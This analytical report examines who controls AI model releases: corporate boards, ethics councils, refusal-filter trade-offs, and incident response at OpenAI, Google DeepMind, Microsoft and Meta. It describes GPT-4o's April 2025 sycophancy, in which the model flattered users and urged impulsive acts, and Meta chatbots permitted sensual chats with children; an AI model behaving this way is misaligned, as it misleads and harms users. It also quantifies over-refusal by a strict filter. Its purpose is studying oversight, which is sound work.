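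In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A director with those views is unlikely to treat a safety briefing as a formality. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions remain confidential.

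### Anthropic's trust and shareholder-elected boards

Anthropic tries to make its board independent through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

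The Trust does not approve releases. When high-risk cases went to the trustees under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, they could question a decision or warn the directors they had elected, who could then press the chief executive or, with enough votes, replace him. The Trust therefore has long-term influence over who runs Anthropic but little chance of stopping an imminent launch. OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a single model, though Anthropic's trustees have fewer ties to the company they oversee.

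Shareholders elect the boards of Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. These boards have general authority over management, which they could use to hold back a model. Their freedom to do so depends partly on who controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, controls a majority of its votes, so he could eventually replace directors who blocked a release he wanted. Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of its votes, but neither is its chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors would have more room to overrule or dismiss a chief executive.

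These boards still have reason to care about safety, since a disaster would cost shareholders money too, but their directors have more reason to weigh the company's losses than the public's. Timing also matters more at Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, because its directors could stop such a release beforehand but could not reverse it once the weights were public.

### Directors who depend on management

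At OpenAI, the company leaders who decide whether to release a model also brief the committee on its safety evaluations. They can influence the result without lying by choosing which tests to describe, how much time to spend on a failure and when to hold the meeting. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings gives him more information, but much of that also comes from management. Because the committee relies heavily on management for information, it may repeat the chief executive's mistakes.

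Kolter and Christiano are specialists who can ask better questions than most directors, but they can't read thousands of test results in the hours a part-time role allows. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain, to which Calvin contributes, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

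There is a case for leaving things roughly as they are. Directors don't need to repeat the tests if they can find out whether the testers are competent and free to speak. Close supervision might also lead a safety team to investigate less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the team would expect directors to redo its work. The argument is weaker when directors are supervising the chief executive, because she already has plenty of information and initiative, and the committee exists to disagree with her when necessary.

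The committee would benefit most from having a few staff of its own during routine launches. They could read the original Capabilities Report, compare it with the raw results and tell members which few pages deserve their attention. The nonprofit seems entitled to ask for such staff, because California's memorandum requires the company to provide the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs and gives the nonprofit's board the final word if they disagree. But an analyst who is on loan from the company and expects to return there may hesitate to embarrass its executives. The nonprofit would do better to employ the analysts itself and use the company's staff for access and technical help.

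Direct reports from the safety team would be faster. OpenAI promised in 2024 that representatives of its safety and security teams would meet the committee regularly, but did not say whether executives would attend or who would choose the representatives. The company could give its head of safety a standing right to meet the committee alone, and require the committee's consent to dismiss her. But the safety team has its own biases, and if directors received every worry, they would soon stop reading carefully. The company could automatically report a short list of events to them, such as a failed safeguard test or a chief executive's decision to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. In the invented case, the committee would then hear of the attack code while the chief executive was still travelling.

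Internal auditors could check whether such reports reach the directors. Many large companies employ them to test whether staff follow company rules, and their head usually reports to a board committee, which helps protect them from executives who dislike a finding. At an AI developer, they might pick three past launches, compare the summaries that directors received with the original test logs, and ask the testers what had been left out. They would need technical training or outside help to do this well, and their findings would usually come too late to affect the launches they examined. But executives would have less reason to slant a summary if they knew that someone would later compare it with the logs.

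OpenAI agreed with California that its for-profit company would have an Audit and Risk Committee of only independent directors. If internal auditors reported to that committee, their findings would go to the company's board rather than to the nonprofit committee that can halt a release. Kolter may attend the audit committee's meetings and could pass on what he hears, but a rule sending safety findings to both committees would be more reliable.

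## How ethics boards and internal review committees work

Directors have little time to review individual models, so many companies also set up committees of employees or outside experts to do it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The term covers both an internal committee that approves launches and an outside panel that meets twice a year to give advice. A company that creates a board has to decide its responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rule and resources, and each choice affects how easily the company can ignore the board.

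### What makes a board hard to ignore

An ethics board can advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. Advice to directors is probably the easiest of these to ignore, because the ethics board usually can't force them to act. Schuett and colleagues expect advice to work better if the ethics board has a direct line to the directors' risk committee and the directors already care about risk. The ethics board's interpretations of the company's principles carry more weight if the principles are public, since outsiders can then object when the company departs from them.

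A board that oversees releases can review each model, or it can write the company's release strategy, for example by making API access the norm for powerful models. Writing the strategy may give the board more influence, because product teams then plan around its rules long before launch. When a board is involved in risk assessment, other teams may rely on it and check less carefully, like the lenient reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

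An external ethics board is a separate legal entity, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. If the company ignores the board, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. If the penalty were $20 million and a month's delay would cost $50 million, the company could save money by launching on time and paying the penalty. The contract may also let the company's directors override the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues describe the option of requiring the directors to match the ethics board's voting majority. If eight of eleven ethics board members voted against a launch, a nine-member board of directors would need seven votes to go ahead.

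An internal board consists of employees, who can get information more easily than outsiders but have less protection from reprisals if they oppose a launch. Management can also disband the board. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Company rules can still require the board's approval, and staff will normally follow those rules, but management can change them.

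Whoever appoints and removes a board's members can influence its decisions. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, and that the board is more independent if it then chooses their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and should never be a response to the member's decisions. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have much weaker protection, because leadership can decline to renew their appointments after a year. Seniority matters most on boards that can only advise, because executives are more likely to listen to senior people. Companies may want famous members mainly for the publicity they bring.

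Voting rules can also determine the outcome. Suppose seven members of a ten-member board meet to vote on a launch. Four votes are enough if the decision needs a majority of those present, but six are required if it needs a majority of all members. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction stops a launch that needs the board's approval, but if the board can only veto, the launch goes ahead.

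A board must also be able to call its own meetings. In the invented case, even a veto would not have helped, because the review body's next meeting was scheduled for after the launch.

Finally, a board needs information and money. A company can withhold a result from an external board, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining several sources of information, because management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective. A company that funds the board directly can put pressure on it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect arrangements, such as a trust that the company funds years in advance.

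### Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

*Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, 2024), Google's technical report on an image generator, describes how the model was tested before it went to Google DeepMind's internal council. While building the model, the developers ran automated checks for banned content such as violence and hate. A separate team then ran "assurance evaluations" to provide evidence for the release decision. This team kept its test data apart from the training data and gave the developers only high-level findings, which made it harder to tune the model to the tests. Internal specialists and recruited participants tried to make the model misbehave. Paid outside experts designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently.

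The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews all this evidence before launch "to make release decisions". Applications that use the model then go through their own safety reviews. The council can therefore approve a model without having considered every setting in which the public will use it.

The assurance team found that Imagen 3's outputs violated Google's content policies less often than Imagen 2's, and it found no evidence of dangerous capabilities in areas such as fraud. It also found bias when it requested pictures of people in 140 professions. In Imagen 3's pictures, 59% of the people had the lightest skin tones, down from 71% for Imagen 2. Among people whose apparent gender was clear, 36% looked female, up from 30%.

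Google released the model. The *Imagen 3* report doesn't record whether the council discussed the bias, set any conditions or disagreed. It also doesn't give the standard the council applied. If the council mainly compared each model with the previous one, it could approve a long series of small improvements without any model becoming good enough.

Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council differently, as evaluating projects against the company's AI principles and "advising and partnering with research and product teams". Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. A product team would have good reason to listen to people that senior even if they could only advise. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by cofounder Shane Legg, works with them on extreme risks from future systems.

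Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while expert reviews and other forums cover applications. It is unclear how the forum relates to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The forum could be the council under another name, or the council could now advise the forum, in which case the council has less power than *Imagen 3* described in 2024. The council probably still exists, since an undated Google page on robotics mentions working with it on safety.

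Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which followed in April, adds an approval step for models that reach set levels of dangerous capability. Google may offer such a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. This is more power than approving a response plan, because the release has to wait for the decision. The same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company of models that might greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. When judging the risk, Google may consider how widely it will offer the model and whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public.

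The framework's short governance section doesn't name the body that makes this judgment, so a tester who opposed a launch couldn't use the framework to find out whom to convince. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, criticises Google for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

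According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google also planned to move some of its reviewers, a responsibility team of about 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September. This would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

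The move could make it easier for reviewers to criticise a model, because they would no longer belong to the organisation that built it. But a department that handles Google's relations with governments has its own reasons to avoid bad news, and reviewers further from the developers may hear about problems later. The move would affect the council most if it included the people who run the assurance evaluations, but it is unclear whether it did.

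### Microsoft's reviews and its joint board with OpenAI

Under Microsoft's responsible AI standard, published in 2022, a product team first assesses the likely effects of what it plans to build. The team must report the project to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if the system's use could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews these "sensitive uses" and can require safeguards or limits on who may use the system.

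Microsoft's Aether committee, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research, advises the company's leadership. Schuett and colleagues report that it has 20 members and regularly invites engineers to its working groups. Aether can contribute expertise that the office lacks, but executives can reject its advice.

The sensitive-uses review depends on product teams to report their own projects. It also works best for a system with a known purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of a general-purpose model can't list most of its thousands of uses before launch, so reviewers also have to judge what the model can do, as Microsoft does under its frontier framework.

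Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to approve either company's most capable models before release. A joint board could be stronger than an internal committee, because neither company alone could rewrite its rules or replace all its members. But that would depend on the board's voting rules, which the companies don't appear to have published. If each company appointed half the members and a release needed a majority, either could block the other's launch. If each company decided on its own models after a joint discussion, the board would only be advisory.

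Both companies also gained from most launches, because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold its models to customers. Their representatives could easily have made the same mistakes, which would have made a second approval less valuable. The board also relied on each company to submit its models, and Microsoft reportedly once tested one without the board's approval. The companies have since renegotiated their partnership, and it is unclear whether the board still operates.

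### Boards of outside experts

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight members, who were to meet four times a year. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned against two of the appointments, and one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google dissolved it about a week after the announcement. The council never reviewed a project, so its failure is evidence that appointments can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether outside advice works.

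Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board for three years. Its 11 members met officially twice a year and kept in touch between meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the board's eleven members resigned and that Axon paused the project. The resignations effectively ended the board. Later that year Axon introduced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

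Meta's Oversight Board has binding power over content on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI model releases. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can bring cases, and so can Meta. The board chooses which cases to hear, and its members deliberate and vote. Meta must carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's wider recommendations about Meta's rules.

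Meta took several steps to make its Oversight Board independent. It funds a trust for several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the members. Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget at $20 million in 2023. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice, and a board committee selects new members. However, Meta appoints the trustees, and the board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

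| Body | Power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Release decisions, according to *Imagen 3*; advice, according to Google DeepMind's website | Probably active |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Active in February |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | Can require safeguards and limits on use | Probably active |
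| Microsoft's Aether committee | Advises leadership | Unclear |
| Deployment Safety Board | Meant to approve the most capable models of Microsoft and OpenAI | Unclear |
| Google's external council | Was to advise | Dissolved in 2019 |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Advised | Effectively ended in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding decisions on content | Probably active |

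### Whether advisory boards change decisions

Critics argue that advisory boards make a company look responsible without changing what it does. Axon's announcement of the school drones fits that description, because the company could cite its ethics board for three years but didn't ask the board about the drones, one of its most controversial products.

In other cases, companies have refused or changed projects after an internal review or outside advice. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2019 that the company had declined to supply face recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras. Microsoft had concluded that the police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often. Reuters reported in 2021 that, after weeks of internal discussion about bias, Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to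 help decide whom to lend to. Schuett and colleagues write that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

It is hard to know how many of these decisions the reviewers caused. Executives might have refused the police contract anyway, and companies are more likely to publicise a refusal that reflects well on them than advice they rejected. The Axon case is better evidence of reviewers' influence because the company had already announced its drone plan and then changed course as its ethics board resigned, but public criticism of putting armed drones in schools probably contributed too.

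Most of these cases also involved one customer or one product. Refusing a police contract costs a large company little compared with delaying the model that most of its revenue depends on. The cases suggest that advice can influence smaller decisions, but they don't show that it would stop a major release.

Advisers who want to stop a major release would have to pressure the company into following their advice. They can publish that advice or resign, and employees can threaten to leave in support. But advisers who resign lose their access to the company, so they can resign over only one release, whereas a board with a veto could block several. Resignation also comes too late if the advisers learn of a release only after the company has published the model's weights.

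Employees on internal committees are less able to apply public pressure, because they may have signed confidentiality agreements and would give up their salaries if they resigned. Their influence depends more on whether executives want to hear objections.

### How far binding power extends

Another criticism is that companies give binding power only to boards with narrow or easy cases. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice. They expected many companies to oppose such a board because it would weaken the company's own power, and noted that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer.

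The Oversight Board's remit is narrow, but it can include hard cases that matter to people around the world. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and referred the decision to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook should not have made it indefinite. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

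Meta probably gave up less by letting an outside board decide about content than it would have by letting one decide about models. Meta can easily restore a deleted post, and the board can usually see the post in dispute. Content cases are also numerous and similar enough for the board to build up precedents. But a company releases only a few major models a year, the evidence for a release decision includes confidential tests, and a month's delay can be very expensive.

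Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is an exception to the claim about narrow powers because it approves frontier model releases, which are among the company's hardest decisions. But the forum is internal, so Google can presumably change its membership and rules. The Deployment Safety Board also had broad power on paper, but it answered to two companies that wanted to sell the models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to combining independence with broad power over releases, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

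Companies have therefore tended to keep control of the boards that decide on releases, and to limit outsiders to advisory roles or narrow subjects. A company reluctant to let outsiders decide every launch could give them the veto suggested earlier for a safety lead, which covers only releases that miss a required safeguard level. Members could apply it using test results, without weighing the model's commercial value. Such a board would need direct access to the tests and probably some full-time members, since two meetings a year would be far too few.

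## What product owners control: access, refusals and default behaviour

A board that judged only whether a model's safeguards passed their tests would leave much of the model's everyday behaviour to product groups. These groups decide how friendly a chatbot sounds, how readily it refuses questions about medicines and whether a fourteen-year-old may use it. These settings can cause harm even when everyone agrees the model was fit to release, and a company can change them many times between major launches.

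### How a company chooses the settings

Access usually comes in tiers, such as a free app, a paid app, an API and an early version for approved customers. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions for models that turn out to be dangerous after launch, but a company could also apply most of them before launch. For example, it can limit how many applications run on the model and how much text the model can process at once. It can also stop the model from using other software or setting its own sub-goals.

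A new version normally reaches people in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for a ChatGPT update. Staff run automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and experienced model designers spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which can block a launch, deal mostly with direct harm by malicious users but also cover the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. If the model might be a frontier model, staff check whether it could help cause severe harm. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the new version to everyone.

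Refusals come partly from training and partly from filters that score each request or answer and block those that score above a chosen threshold. To shape a model's default personality, OpenAI starts from its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Whoever sets the relative weights of these signals therefore has a large influence on the model's character. Staff can then adjust its behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation.

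A company setting age limits has to choose a minimum age, decide which features to keep from teenagers and find a way to tell which users are teenagers. It also decides what to record when monitoring use and which events should alert someone.

Frontier safety frameworks cover these settings only where they guard against the dangers the framework tracks. Judging mainly by OpenAI's rules, the boundary falls roughly here:

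| Setting | What a frontier safety framework may govern | What it usually leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may use dangerous cyber or biological abilities | Prices, free and paid tiers |
| Rollout | Tests before release | Size and length of user trials |
| Refusals | Requests that could lead to severe harm | Insults, sexual content, most medical and legal advice |
| Default personality | Very little | Warmth, tone, flattery |
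| Age limits | Very little | Minimum age, teenage versions, parental controls |
| Monitoring | Severe misuse, safeguards that fail | Complaints, satisfaction, usage |

Other safety and policy staff also set rules for the last column, so product groups don't have complete freedom there. But a product owner is still much like the agent who chooses freely up to a cap, and there may be hardly any cap on personality.

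### A filter that two teams would set differently

A hypothetical chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its engineers can make the filter strict or loose.

| Daily result | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 500 (5%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1 million (1%) | About 100,000 (0.1%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 7.8% |

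The safety team is responsible for harmful requests, and the strict filter misses two thirds fewer of them than the loose one. But it also wrongly refuses 900,000 more customer requests every day, and the product owner is responsible for those customers. Someone who makes ten harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every ten days under the strict filter and once every hundred days under the loose one.

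Both teams have read the figures correctly. The strict filter blocks 900 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, so it is better only if missing a harmful request is more than 900 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Missing a request for help with a poisoning is surely that bad, but missing a request for an insulting limerick probably isn't.

The teams also have different evidence. Customers complain about mistaken refusals, but people who get harmful answers rarely report them. About one in 198,000 requests that pass the strict filter is harmful, so staff who read 10,000 of them at random would probably find none. The product owner can therefore cite a thousand complaints, while the safety team has only an estimate of how many harmful requests get through.

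A shared rule would have to define harmful requests by category and set, for each category, how many mistaken refusals the company will accept to stop one harmful request. It would also have to specify how to measure the harmful requests that get through, since an attacker who fails once can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed 23% of the time against the strict filter and 56% of the time against the loose one. A test that counted only single attempts would therefore underestimate how often attackers get past either filter.

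The rule should also specify when the company will reconsider the setting. If harmful requests rose tenfold, the strict filter would block only about 90 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. The two teams also need to know who may change the threshold. They might let the safety team tighten it immediately for a few days but require both teams to agree to loosen it.

Sometimes the company can avoid choosing between the two filters. Suppose it sends everything the strict filter flags, about 1% of traffic, to a slower and more careful check. If this check clears 90% of the harmless requests and mistakenly clears 2% of the harmful ones, the company blocks about 100,000 harmless requests, as the loose filter does, but misses only 690 harmful ones. The safety team might still prefer the strict filter alone, which misses 500, but it would have much less reason to object.

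### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to weigh favourable user data against its testers' doubts when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It had already made several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The new update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

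OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them to please them. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before launch, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no launch test measured it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

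OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a commentator on AI software, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests override the testers' impressions. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or how large the update's advantage was in the user test.

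The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it compared those ratings, among other things, in the test. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when a company measures approval. The test therefore shared a weakness with the training, while the testers were judging something else.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made it clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

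OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. It was also exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on the defaults. These measures would move some authority from the product group to users, although some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users presumably liked the sycophantic responses.

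In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem was only indirect or a matter of judgment. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

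OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised the same month, would probably not have stopped the update, because sycophancy doesn't fall under any of the dangers it tracks. The new rule fills that gap, but the 2 May account doesn't name anyone who can insist on blocking a release, so the testers may still only be able to advise.

Blocking every update that a tester dislikes would also be a mistake, since any change of tone will bother someone. OpenAI could instead ask testers to write down their doubts before they see the user data, and hold the update for a few days while staff design a test for what the testers noticed. OpenAI expected hardly anyone to notice this update, so a few days' delay would have done little harm.

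### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

At Meta, several departments approved chatbot behaviour that the company later disowned. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a Reuters investigation from August 2025, describes an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. One passage allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

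Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages about children were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. It did so only after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company did not provide the revised document.

If the passages were a mistake, three departments approved the document without correcting them, perhaps because each checked only its own part of a very long text or assumed that another had considered the risk to children. If they were intentional, the reviewers accepted a rule that Meta could not defend in public. In either case, more signatures would have helped only if a signer had been responsible for children's safety and had read those pages.

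Court documents from January 2026 show that some of Meta's staff had objected to related plans two years earlier. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the filing, reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it was "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbot characters under 18 that adults could use. Antigone Davis, head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of them.

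The messages suggest that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, accepted some of these objections. In February 2024 one employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

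New Mexico alleged that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking" documents. He said even these showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not create underage romantic characters. The messages partly support both sides, because Zuckerberg appears to have agreed with the safety staff about underage romantic characters but disagreed about parental controls.

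Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The evidence that he refused parental controls is an exchange between two employees about what product leaders had told them. Either the leaders described his view accurately, and the person entitled to overrule the safety staff had done so, or they exaggerated it, and the product group claimed more support from him than it had. If he had issued a short decision in his own name, with reasons, the safety staff would have known which was true.

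Senator Markey had also warned Meta in 2023 about the risks of chatbots to minors. According to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026), Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in January 2026, saying it was developing a new version for them. The suspension came as the New Mexico trial approached, so it is hard to say how much the objections inside the company contributed to it.

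In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The order sets no deadline for the changes, and many of them depend on checking users' ages, which federal privacy law makes difficult for children under 13 (Education Week, *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards*, 2026). Meta faces the same difficulty in enforcing any age limit of its own.

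### Error budgets

At both OpenAI and Meta, staff with doubts had to persuade people who wanted to go ahead. Google faces a similar conflict over the reliability of its online services. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, writes that most outages result from deploying a change, so developers who want new features come into conflict with the site reliability engineers who keep the services running. Google handles this conflict with a rule that both sides agree on in advance.

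Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how engineers and product owners agree on a target for how reliable a service should be. The amount of failure the target allows is the error budget. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The product group releases new features as planned until failures use up the budget, and then releases stop.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* counts failures over the preceding four weeks, which makes the allowance about 40 minutes at the same target. If the service exceeds that allowance, the team halts all changes except fixes for the most urgent problems and security flaws, according to Real Python's programming reference *error budget*.

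Under this rule, the product owner decides when to release while the service is reliable and loses that power when it isn't, and no meeting is needed to make the change. The engineers don't have to prove that the next release is dangerous or accuse anyone of carelessness. Google's policy states that a halt is not a punishment and gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability. Product owners who want to launch something next week also have a reason to prevent failures this week.

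People still exercise some judgment. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the developers' time on reliability. In one of Google's worked cases, a service fails half the time for an hour, for no obvious reason, and exceeds its budget. Engineers and developers investigate for a week. The engineers pause new features only if the cause is still unknown after that, and the pause lasts until the outage is more than 30 days old.

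### Whether a company could budget harm

The invented chatbot could have a budget too. If the two teams allowed 30,000 missed harmful requests in 30 days, the loose filter, which misses 1,500 a day, would use up the budget in 20 days, and the strict filter would then take over automatically. The product owner might ask for a budget of 15 million mistaken refusals over the same period, which the strict filter would use up in 15 days. No mixture of the two settings would stay within both budgets, so the teams would have to improve the filter or change a budget. Adding the slower check would meet both budgets, with 20,700 misses and about 3 million mistaken refusals.

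But outages are easier to budget than harm. A company can detect an outage within minutes, whereas most missed harmful requests go unnoticed, so a team that stopped looking for them would seem to have plenty of budget left. One minute of an outage is also much like another, while a single missed request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than every other miss that month.

The remedy would also have to change. When a harm budget runs out, the company needs to restrict the live model, for example by tightening its filter, or go back to an earlier version. Stopping releases makes a service more reliable because changes cause most outages, but a harmful model keeps doing harm if nobody changes it. If OpenAI had responded to the sycophancy problem by freezing all changes to ChatGPT, everyone would have kept the flattering version.

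An outage mostly affects the service's own customers, who also benefit from new features, but harm from an AI model can fall on strangers who gain nothing from a faster launch and never agreed to the budget. An outage also drops out of the calculation after 30 days, whereas good performance afterwards can't undo an injury or death. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a chapter on Google's methods, argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

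Budgets therefore suit harms that are frequent, mild and easy to count, such as mistaken refusals or flattering answers in a fixed set of test conversations. For severe harm, a company could instead budget failures of its precautions. It can count the minutes its monitoring is down, as it does for outages, and could narrow access automatically once they exceed an agreed limit. For some failures, the budget should be zero. One confirmed sexual conversation between a chatbot and a child should be enough to shift authority to the safety team.

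### Who may restrict or withdraw a released model

After launch, someone needs the authority to tighten the filter, cut off a group of users or take the model down. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a response involves product teams, safety engineers, senior executives and sometimes outsiders, and recommend giving the process one clearly identified owner. They suggest a security operations centre, which typically watches a company's systems around the clock. A trust and safety team, which already deals with misuse, could do much of the work instead.

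They want a written plan that says who can make which decisions, and who takes over if the most senior people are unavailable. Some responses should be automatic. For example, a filter has to block instructions for making a new pathogen before a user can read them, which leaves no time to ask anyone. But automatic rules cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, so staff also need the power to act when no threshold has been crossed.

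In one of their invented cases, a company raises the hourly limit on requests per user, which makes it practical to build agents that run by themselves. Journalists discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The manager of the operations centre takes the matter to the company's chief information security officer, and the company restores the old limit except for approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services.

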